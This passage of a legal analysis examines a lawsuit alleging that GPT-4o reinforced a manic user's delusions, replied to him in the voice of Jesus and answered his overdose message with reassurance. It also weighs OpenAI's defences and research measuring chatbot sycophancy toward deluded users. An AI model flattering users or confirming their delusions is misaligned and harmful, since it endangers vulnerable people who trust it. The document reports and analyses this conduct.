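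The argument about existing illness also applies to Lines, and may be stronger in his case. His diagnosis and the episode on the plane both came before GPT-4o's first quoted reply to his delusion, and OpenAI can say that mania can cause religious delusions without a chatbot. Deciding how much of the overdose his illness explains will require medical evidence. The diagnosis also helps Lines, because he says he told ChatGPT about it months before the crisis. Adam's history may not have helped his parents in this way.

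Whether the argument about referrals applies to Lines's case depends on the messages that Lines's lawyers left out. Even a large number of referrals would not settle the matter, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still give a terrible answer at a critical moment. In *Raine*, the parents' complaint counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, Bloomberg Government reported. The complaint also said OpenAI's systems had found 377 messages with self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). Both counts are compatible with OpenAI's hundred referrals.

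OpenAI also said the Raines had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, saying it wanted to limit how much sensitive material became public. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked people to reserve judgment on all these lawsuits, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

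This is a fair request, and it applies to the excerpts from Lines's chats too, but the missing messages wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI. According to an update on OpenAI's own page, the Raines had chosen by December 2025 to keep only part of the transcripts under seal, so they don't seem to have been afraid of what the context would show.

Lines's survival also affects this defence at trial, because OpenAI can question him about his sleep, his medication and what else was happening in his life that month. But he might be a very persuasive witness, and the Raines' lawyers have no such witness.

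### Misuse and the terms of use

In the most criticised part of the *Raine* answer, OpenAI's lawyers blamed Adam. They wrote that, to the extent that anything had caused his death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Futurism called the argument shocking. Lawyers often list every possible defence in an answer to avoid losing any they omit, so OpenAI may have included this one more as a precaution than because it plans to argue it to a jury.

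Some of the alleged misuse has no counterpart in Lines's case. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported OpenAI's statement that its terms barred people under 18, but Lines was an adult with a paid subscription. OpenAI also accused Adam of getting around its safeguards, which the terms forbid. Lines never tries to do that in the quoted chats. Even if he asked GPT-4o to speak as Jesus, making a request that the model follows is hardly bypassing its protections.

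The ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm does cover adults, but OpenAI would have trouble relying on it. The company says it trains ChatGPT to respond to people in distress, so it must expect such people to use it. Under California's model jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it should count as the sole cause of the harm. It isn't extraordinary for a suicidal person to tell a chatbot that he is suffering. OpenAI has a better chance of reducing the damages, because a California jury can assign a plaintiff a share of the fault. It could point out that Lines went on using ChatGPT after writing that its replies were "GPT manipulation", though his lawyers would answer that he was manic by then.

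Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). This reply applies even better to Lines than to Adam, since Lines mostly just answered GPT-4o's questions.

OpenAI's terms also state that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" and cap the company's liability, usually at the greater of $100 and what the user paid over the previous year, or about $240 for Lines. In principle, these terms are easier to enforce against him than against Adam, because a minor can generally cancel a contract and an adult can't. But in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a contract limiting a car dealer's liability didn't affect a strict liability claim against the dealer. A waiver can sometimes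 defeat a claim for ordinary negligence, though generally not one for gross negligence. So the terms might matter most if a judge rules that ChatGPT isn't a product and leaves Lines with his negligence claims.

Another provision in the terms could affect Lines more. It sends most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration unless the user opts out soon after accepting the terms. If OpenAI invoked it successfully, Lines would not get a jury trial. OpenAI may not want to, since the company supported putting the similar cases before one judge, and forcing a man who nearly died into a private hearing would look bad.

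OpenAI also argued in *Raine* that its FAQ page tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them. It could cite the same page against Lines, who said in a statement quoted by So that OpenAI launched its products without "any warnings to users". A warning about factual errors would be a good defence if Lines had acted on incorrect information, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to be warned that the chatbot may agree with his delusions.

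### The Florida State University case

OpenAI has made a different argument in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of two men killed there on 17 April 2025, sued OpenAI and the gunman in federal court in May 2026, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026). In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, known as the Joshi case. It said it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

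OpenAI's foreseeability argument is weaker here than in the Joshi case, where the company would have had to predict that a user would commit a crime against strangers. Lines was both the user and the person hurt, and his messages described the danger. OpenAI can still argue that no employee read them. Whether telling ChatGPT counts as telling the company may therefore matter more in this case than whether harm to a manic, suicidal man was foreseeable.

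OpenAI's argument in the Joshi case that it had no duty to warn mostly doesn't apply to Lines's case. The warning in Joshi would presumably have gone to the police or to potential victims, and courts are reluctant to make anyone responsible for controlling someone else's behaviour. Lines complains that OpenAI didn't warn him, and manufacturers routinely have to warn the people who use their products. The argument applies better to his complaint that OpenAI should have flagged his chats for a person to review and act on.

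In public, OpenAI has also defended ChatGPT's replies to the gunman as factual answers from a general-purpose tool. It could hardly use that defence for a promise that Jesus was about to appear in Lines's home. Its constitutional defence might apply more easily to Lines's case, though Chabba's widow told the court in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

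### A general tool for adults

These legal arguments reflect a broader one about what ChatGPT is for. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used it each week, including to learn skills and navigate the healthcare system. With that many users, some will be manic or suicidal on any given day, whatever the design. But OpenAI estimates that they are a tiny share of users, so it can reasonably question whether everyone else should have a colder and more suspicious chatbot.

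OpenAI can also argue that many distressed users benefit from ChatGPT. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or who is ashamed to phone a friend at three in the morning, may find it easier to tell a machine the truth. If ChatGPT then persuades them to see a doctor, that benefit will never appear in a lawsuit. This is plausible, but OpenAI's February post doesn't measure such benefits. The figure of 900 million users doesn't show how many people in crisis ChatGPT helped, or whether GPT-4o had to flatter them to do so.

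Privacy is another part of OpenAI's case. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Many users would agree with that policy, but Lines's case shows its risks. Reuters reports that law enforcement officers found him after the overdose.

Altman has also said that OpenAI wants to "treat our adult users like adults". In September 2025 he gave the example of an adult who wants help writing a story in which a character dies by suicide, and said that ChatGPT should help, which seems right. But a novelist knows the story is fiction, whereas Lines says he thought he was talking to Jesus. OpenAI could respect his choice to hear from a divine being only if he understood that a language model was writing the replies.

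OpenAI has changed its mind about how far to take this principle. Altman said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and would now relax many of those limits. Lines's lawyers could use this remark too, because a company that can tighten and loosen its restrictions within a few months can't easily claim that its chatbot's manner was beyond its control.

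Some writers not involved in the litigation also oppose liability. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, points out that many factors influence any suicide, so a court would have to examine causation case by case. It also argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots generate. Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at the Hoover Institution, rejects the idea that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, he said that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". That is true of literature, but when a user asks whether he is delusional, a chatbot can tell him he isn't, which a novel can't do.

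OpenAI could also argue that competitors' chatbots have the same problem. Michigan Public describes a support group whose members report disturbing conversations with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as well as ChatGPT. This argument helps a little against a negligence claim, but much less against a strict liability claim, because a whole industry can sell a defective design.

### The safeguards since August 2025

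OpenAI has announced a series of changes since Lines's overdose. It offers them as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

| Announced | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break during long sessions; work on detecting signs of distress |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, which OpenAI describes as less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to encourage emotional reliance |
| 26 August 2025 | Plans for stronger safeguards in long conversations, better de-escalation and easier access to emergency services |
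| September 2025 | Parental controls, with alerts to parents about a teenager's safety |
| 27 October 2025 | Revised responses to people in distress, more referrals to crisis lines, and a switch to safer models for sensitive conversations |
| 27 February 2026 | A planned "trusted contact" feature for adults; new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health |

Parental controls would not have helped a 34-year-old. The trusted contact feature offers a way around the conflict between safety and privacy by letting an adult name someone whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to need support. For a person with bipolar disorder, it could work like the instructions some patients write while well, telling doctors and family what to do if the patient becomes ill. It would protect only people who had set it up in advance, and a manic user might turn it off. But Lines was well enough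 in 2024 to tell ChatGPT about his diagnosis, so he might have been willing to name a relative.

### Can Lines use the later safeguards as evidence?

A juror might wonder why OpenAI didn't have these safeguards in March if it could add them in August. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code limits that argument. If someone takes a precaution after an accident, and it would have made the accident less likely, the other side can't use it to prove negligence or "culpable conduct". Without this rule, people might leave a hazard in place for fear that repairing it would look like an admission of fault. The rule counts from the date of the injury, so every change in the table is a later repair in Lines's case, even though OpenAI made most of them before he sued.

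The rule has a large exception for strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), an off-road vehicle plunged into a canyon, injuring a man who blamed its aluminium gearbox. After the accident, the manufacturer switched to a stronger iron, and the California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. The court reasoned that section 1151 doesn't apply to strict liability, which doesn't depend on culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect alone just to keep evidence out of one trial, since it would then face many more injuries and lawsuits. That reasoning fits a company with 900 million weekly users well. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court applied the exception to warnings added after an accident.

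Lines could therefore show the jury OpenAI's later changes to support his strict liability claims, but not to prove that OpenAI was careless. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the evidence for some claims and ignore it for others, which is hard to do. The judge could also exclude the evidence if it seemed likely to mislead them.

If the jury is allowed to hear about a later change, it must still decide how much the change proves. The law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, which represents injured people, accepts in *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* that later changes "do not necessarily determine liability". A reminder to take a break requires no scientific breakthrough, so OpenAI could surely have added one before March 2025, but it might not have stopped Lines. Better recognition of delusions would have helped him far more, but OpenAI can argue more credibly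 that it took time to develop.

The exception also makes the choice of court important, because the equivalent federal rule bars evidence of later repairs even in strict liability cases. Soelberg's estate therefore has a harder task in *Lyons* than Lines does in San Francisco. Lines would lose most of this advantage if the judge held that ChatGPT isn't a product, because section 1151 would stop him from using the later safeguards to prove his remaining negligence claims. He could still use the safeguards for other purposes, such as to rebut an OpenAI witness who testified that nobody could have built them.

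## Is a chatbot a product, or is its output protected speech?

If a judge held that ChatGPT isn't a product, Lines would lose his strict liability claims as well as the evidence about later safeguards, because strict liability covers products, not services or ideas. He would then have to rely mainly on his negligence claims, and OpenAI would no longer have to justify GPT-4o's design. A successful free speech defence could hurt his case even more, because the First Amendment can also defeat a negligence claim.

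OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In the coordinated proceeding, it has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026, it argued in three lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) asserts that ChatGPT and GPT-4o are products but doesn't argue the point. A complaint doesn't have to contain legal argument, but Lines's lawyers will need one if OpenAI files a demurrer.

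### Why strict liability stops at products

According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California Supreme Court justice Roger Traynor did much to create strict product liability. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, he argued that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody could prove negligence. He reasoned that a shopper couldn't inspect the bottle properly or find out what had gone wrong at the factory, while the company could prevent many such accidents and insure against the rest. The court adopted his view in 1963.

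Services seemed different because a customer usually deals directly with the person doing the work. If a plumber floods the kitchen, the customer knows whom to blame and has a reasonable chance of proving carelessness.

By that reasoning, ChatGPT looks more like the bottle. OpenAI supplies the same model to hundreds of millions of people who can't inspect it, and no employee uses judgment about individual replies. But Lines also had an account, a monthly subscription and a contract with OpenAI, and the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. That continuing relationship is more typical of a service.

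The standard definition of a product doesn't settle whether a chatbot is one. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property, but it can also include intangible things, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar way. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. For this, Ayanian cites a 1984 California tax case about programs on punched cards, which is weak support for a rule about injuries from chatbots.

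### The mushroom guide and the aviation chart

OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher and lost in the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges treated a book's paper and binding as a product, but not the ideas in it. They worried that strict liability would deter authors and publishers from sharing ideas. They also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, so the negligence claim failed too.

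OpenAI can argue that Lines was also hurt by words, and that a conversation about whether doubt is part of faith is exactly the kind of speech the judges in *Winter* wanted to protect.

Lines's lawyers can answer that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas OpenAI built the system that composed the replies. The judges in *Winter* also left room for exceptions. They compared aviation charts to a compass and suggested that software might be a product if it failed to work as designed.

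*Winter* doesn't bind California's state judges either, but trial judges in San Francisco must follow *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), a published decision of the state's Court of Appeal. In that case, a plane hit a hill missing from the pilot's approach chart, and the court held that strict liability applied to the chart even though the error was in the information. But a pilot uses a chart as an instrument, and anyone can check it against the ground, so *Fluor* is more useful in a suit against a navigation app than in one against a chatbot that discusses scripture.

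### What judges decided about social media

Several judges have ruled differently on whether intangible software can be a product under California law, mostly in lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming young users.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court took the narrow view in the group of cases that includes *K.G.M. v. Meta*. In 2023 she rejected the product claims on demurrer because social media platforms are intangible and people use them in too many different ways for either of California's design tests to work. Applying product law, she wrote, would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". But she thought negligence law was flexible enough to cover the new technology, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff won without establishing that the platforms were products, so Lines could still win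 his case even if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

The plaintiffs in *Neville v. Snap* sued over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users. The judge in that case, by contrast, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to decide such an unsettled question on demurrer. If Schulman took the same approach in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs would get discovery before he had to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

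Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the parallel federal cases in Oakland, examined each alleged defect separately in her November 2023 *Order granting and denying in part*, rejecting an "all or nothing" approach. She allowed product claims about features such as age checks and parental controls, which resemble physical safeguards like a childproof cap on a medicine bottle.

Courts have also disagreed about whether Uber's app is a product. Two California courts treated it as part of a transport service, while a federal court applying California law held that it was a product because Uber designed and distributed the interface.

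SCOCAblog argues that all such apps are products, even if they personalise content, because the underlying software is the same for everyone. On this view, an app is like a hammer, which is a product whatever the buyer builds with it. The argument is persuasive for social media, where other users write most of the posts and a plaintiff can object to an endless feed without objecting to any particular post. The argument is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because GPT-4o generated every reply that Lines complains about.

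None of these rulings binds Schulman, because one trial judge doesn't have to follow another. Negligence isn't a guaranteed alternative either. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. But the districts sued over harm to children, while Lines is suing over his own injuries, a much more ordinary negligence claim.

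### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The closest ruling on a chatbot comes from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become dependent on the company's chatbots, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and on 21 May 2025 she let most of it go ahead.

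Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She classed the chatbots' sexual messages and remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems, and the chatbots' human mannerisms as design. She accepted that the messages may have harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of" the alleged design defects.

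That last step is too broad. Every chatbot reply depends on how somebody designed the chatbot, so the same reasoning could turn almost any complaint about words into a complaint about design. It would be more useful to ask whether the fix the plaintiff wants would change how the app works or what it may output.

The ruling also has limited authority. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. Dupré reports in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* that Character.AI pointed out she had not been ready to rule on all its arguments. She never ruled on the rest, because the parties settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal. Lines's lawyers, who also represented Garcia, can cite the ruling as an example, but it applied Florida law and no California judge has to follow it.

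No known ruling had settled whether ChatGPT itself is a product by early December 2026. Judge Richard Seeborg did not address the question in April 2026, when he refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death. He decided only that a parallel state case, brought by the estate of Soelberg's mother, might not resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. For example, GPT-4o might have encouraged Soelberg to harm himself but not to kill his mother, and OpenAI might have known about only one of those risks.

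Judge Seeborg decided only that the federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI would not be halted (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). As a result, a federal judge and a state judge may each have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and they could disagree.

### Sorting the defects in Lines's case

Applying Conway's distinction to Lines's allegations shows how awkward it is for a chatbot.

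| Alleged defect | Content or design? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Design | It stores and supplies details whatever the subject |
| No warnings about dependence and no reminders that ChatGPT is automated | Design | OpenAI could add both without changing GPT-4o's other replies |
| No automatic end to self-harm conversations | Mostly design | A cut-off works like a safety switch, but what people write has to trigger it |
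| Follow-up questions | Both | The habit is a design choice, but the harm depends on the question |
| Human-like manner | Both | Conway called this design, yet it consists largely of phrases such as "I'm here" |
| Sycophancy | Both | Training produces the tendency, which appears only in the replies |
| Replies as Jesus, and replies about leaving "this timeline" | Mostly content | The objection is to what the words meant |

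The replies most likely to shock a jury are therefore the hardest to call a product defect. Features such as Memory fit product law best, but they are harder to link to the overdose. Lines can show that GPT-4o spoke to him as Jesus, while it is less obvious that switching off Memory would have prevented the overdose.

Sycophancy matters most and is the hardest to classify. Lines's lawyers can argue that a tendency to agree with users has no message of its own, so they aren't objecting to any idea. A model that assures one man he is Jesus might confirm a different delusion for someone else. Experts could test this by giving the model many different false beliefs and counting how often it agreed, much as engineers test a brake on different roads. If Putnam had sold a mushroom guide that changed its text to call a mushroom edible whenever the reader hoped it was, few people would have said the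 problem was the book's ideas.

OpenAI can reply that any fix for sycophancy involves a rule about what ChatGPT says. To satisfy Lines, GPT-4o would have had to tell him that he might be ill, or at least stop telling him that he might be chosen. Both are claims about the world, and some religious users would reject the claim that they might be ill but welcome the claim that they might be chosen.

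This counterargument has some force, but it would also protect a chatbot whose makers deliberately trained it to agree with every delusion, and judges are unlikely to accept that. They will probably allow a claim about a chatbot's general tendency but be more reluctant to treat a single terrible reply as a defect. Lines's lawyers could still use the terrible replies as evidence of the tendency.

### The First Amendment

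The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, including a court's power to order a company to pay damages for what the company said. OpenAI could claim that GPT-4o's replies are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them.

In *Garcia*, Character.AI relied on its users' free speech rights. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the US Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared the output to video game characters and social media posts without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" express anything. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands its decisions to an AI tool is making an expressive choice. *In lawsuit over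 teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reported, fairly accurately, that Conway had rejected the free speech defence "at least for now".

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". The criticism has merit, because people read a chatbot's replies for their meaning. If California banned chatbots from criticising the governor, most judges would surely see a First Amendment problem, even though no human had written the criticism. A higher court may well hold that some chatbot output is speech.

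Lines could still win if ChatGPT's output counted as speech, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech in all circumstances. Garcia also argued that even if the chatbot's outputs were speech, the protection would not extend to the harmful ones that led to her son's suicide, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

Courts have reached different results in cases about people who encouraged suicide. In 2014, in the prosecution of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide.

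In California, OpenAI can cite *McCollum*, the case about Ozzy Osbourne's songs. Lines has a good answer in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered money to listeners who found a disc jockey as he drove around the area. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, ruling that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

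The judges in *McCollum* distinguished *Weirum* because the station had urged people to act immediately, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years before the death. GPT-4o's live replies on 28 March were closer to the broadcast than to the songs. OpenAI's best response is that the station's staff planned the contest, but nobody at OpenAI chose the words Lines read.

The free speech defence may work better against the injunction than against the damages claim. An order to refuse questions about suicide methods would restrict speech because of its content, so OpenAI could demand a strong justification. An order to display warnings would compel speech, but courts often allow this when the warnings state plain facts. A reminder that the user is talking to a machine would be easy to defend, but a warning that ChatGPT causes psychological dependence would be harder because OpenAI disputes how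 its chatbot affects people.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects companies that host other people's content. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but usually not Meta. The protection applies only to information from "another information content provider", which means anyone else responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it.

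That wording is a serious problem for OpenAI, because its own model generated the replies. OpenAI still included Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*. It could argue that a language model recombines other people's writing in response to what the user types. But no third party wrote the GPT-4o reply that promised Jesus would come to Lines in person, and a company that develops text even in part loses the protection for it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's main drafters, have said that it wasn't intended for generative AI.

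National Law Review also considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now concentrate on design features. Lines needs that strategy less against this defence than social media plaintiffs do, because they have to show that their complaint isn't really about other users' posts, and his case involves no such posts.

Section 230 is also hard to reconcile with the First Amendment defence, because OpenAI would have to describe the replies as someone else's words under Section 230 and as its own speech under the First Amendment. The company could avoid the contradiction by relying only on users' right to receive the replies, as Character.AI did.

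### Blaming the machine

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. So OpenAI also can't disown GPT-4o's words by telling a jury, for example, that the model decided for itself to speak as Jesus.

Lines's lawyers quote that ban but not the subsection after it, which preserves other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault. So OpenAI can argue that Lines's illness caused the overdose, or that the company could not have foreseen what happened. Section 1714.46 also doesn't make AI a product or its developer strictly liable, so OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT is a service and that the First Amendment protects its replies.

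The boundary may be hard to draw. National Law Review notes that developers may argue they can't trace a particular reply to any identifiable piece of programming, which would make it difficult to look for a design defect in the usual way. OpenAI could present this as a technical explanation, and Lines's lawyers would call it the forbidden defence in different words. A sensible judge would probably let engineers explain how training shapes a model's replies, but stop OpenAI's lawyers from arguing that the company therefore isn't responsible for them.

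OpenAI could also object that the section took effect on 1 January 2026, nine months after the overdose. Lines has a better answer here than he does for the new statute on medical titles, because a rule about what a defendant may argue can apply to later trials without holding past conduct to a new standard. OpenAI might reply that removing a defence increases its liability for something it did in 2025. The dispute may not matter much to the strict liability claims, since a manufacturer was never likely to defeat those claims by blaming its own product.

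## Did GPT-4o's design make it reinforce delusions?

There is good evidence that GPT-4o was prone to reinforcing delusions. OpenAI has explained how its training can make a model too agreeable, and researchers have tested GPT-4o on invented and real conversations with deluded users. It is harder to establish which part of the design produced the replies Lines received, partly because OpenAI updated GPT-4o the day before his overdose.

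### How the replies could have arisen

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two main stages in turning a language model into a chatbot. First, OpenAI trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Then it has the model write replies to many prompts, scores the replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

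People often like replies that agree with them, so a model can score higher by agreeing, whether or not the user is right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers. On this account, GPT-4o could tell a man he might have a divine calling without anyone at OpenAI intending it. If agreement usually scored well when users shared poems and business plans, the same tendency could affect replies to someone who thought he was the son of man.

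OpenAI has acknowledged this mechanism in one GPT-4o update, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in April 2025. Its role in the March replies is an inference, but a reasonable one, because user approval mattered before April too. In August 2024, OpenAI announced in its release notes a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer", but said it couldn't specify exactly how the replies differed.

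The conversation itself also shapes the replies. Each time Lines sent a message, GPT-4o generated a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it had replied in the voice of Jesus, it became more likely to do so again. When Lines complained of "GPT manipulation", the conversation may have read like a dialogue between Christ and a doubting believer, and in most such dialogues Christ reassures the believer.

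That explanation is a guess about Lines's chats, but researchers have seen something like it in another model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations with deluded users to a range of models. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen, writes out its reasoning before it replies. That reasoning often justified going along with the user by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

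Long conversations make the problem worse. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel quote OpenAI's August 2025 admission that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". In the best measurement, Moore and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to the conversations they chose for that test, and in 41.1% when they added 350 earlier messages to its input. GPT-4o may well have had the same problem, but the complaint doesn't give the length of any of Lines's conversations, so nobody outside the case can tell how much this weakness affected him.

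Finally, ChatGPT's Memory feature could carry details from one conversation into the next. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally. How Memory could have affected Lines depends on the date.

### Which GPT-4o was Lines using?

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI changed | Where Lines was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January | GPT-4o: more recent knowledge, better image analysis, more emoji | Twelve days before the incident on the plane |
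| 27 March | GPT-4o: better at following instructions and inferring what users mean | The day before the overdose |
| 10 April | Memory: began to draw on all past conversations | Thirteen days after the overdose |
| 24–25 April | GPT-4o: the update OpenAI soon called sycophantic | Using ChatGPT almost daily |
| 28–29 April | GPT-4o: return to the previous version | Still using it almost daily |

The lawyers' most damaging quotation from OpenAI is its admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It comes from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post OpenAI published on 29 April 2025 about an update it had released the week before. The overdose happened a month earlier, and every reply the lawyers quote from March and April came before that update. The admission is therefore about a later version of GPT-4o than the one that answered Lines, although the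 lawyers use it as if it were about the same version.

In the same post, OpenAI said the version it had restored had "more balanced behavior". That version was apparently the one from 27 March. If Lines already had it on 28 March, it was the model that replied to "I took enough" with a promise of support, and OpenAI's description of it may prove embarrassing.

Lines probably had the March update. The Decoder's *OpenAI enhances GPT-4o with improved instruction following and more* reported that subscribers got it first, and Lines was a subscriber. But OpenAI took two days to release its April update to everyone, so a delay in March is possible too. The lawyers don't mention the March update by date. They should, because early testers told OpenAI that the new version seemed better at understanding the "implied intent" behind their prompts, and GPT-4o needed to understand what Lines meant that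 night.

The update also complicates his claim. The January version must have produced the exchange of 1 March, so if a newer version produced the replies of 28 March, Lines has to show that both had the defect. That shouldn't be too difficult if he defines the defect as a general tendency to agree with users, but it would be difficult if he blamed a particular change that OpenAI made in one version.

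The lawyers blame the updates of November 2024 and January 2025, which they say OpenAI designed to detect users' emotions and mirror their tone. OpenAI described much less in its release notes. It promised "audience-aware" writing in November, and said in January that GPT-4o might use more emoji if the user did. The notes may be incomplete, since OpenAI conceded that its notes for the April update left out too much, but on present evidence the lawyers are guessing at the updates' purpose.

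They have overlooked better material in OpenAI's post of 2 May, which disclosed that the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no specific pre-release test for it. OpenAI began adding one only after withdrawing the April update, so it must have released the January and March versions without one. It can reply that its main reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check until April, but it would have had trouble knowing that without a test.

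### What Memory could recall

In March 2025, ChatGPT's Memory feature was a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could read and delete the notes, and OpenAI was trying to steer ChatGPT away from saving health details unless a user asked it to. ChatGPT did not begin drawing on all of a user's past conversations until 10 April, and a later OpenAI account of the feature also dates the change to that month.

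This weakens the allegation that OpenAI had built a "psychiatric profile" of Lines by the time of the overdose, because ChatGPT could draw only on its saved notes, and OpenAI's stated aim was to keep his diagnosis out of them. But that aim is weak evidence of what the notes actually contained. Lines should be able to check them in his settings, unless he has deleted them.

When GPT-4o asked on 3 April about going "dark for real", ChatGPT could not yet search his old conversations. The model could therefore have drawn on his March messages about going "offline" only if he was continuing the same conversation or ChatGPT had saved a note about them.

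Memory might also have carried the Jesus persona between several conversations in March, but Lines could have done so himself. On 22 March he opened an exchange by addressing GPT-4o as Jesus Christ, and a model that tends to agree with users would need little more prompting than that to adopt the persona. This explanation doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it makes sycophancy a more likely cause than Memory.

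### Tests with invented users

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 conversations scripted by a clinician, each 12 turns long. In each one, the user starts out lonely or curious, becomes deluded and finally proposes to act on the delusion. The user is open about the delusion and the harmful plan in half of the scripts and only hints at them in the rest.

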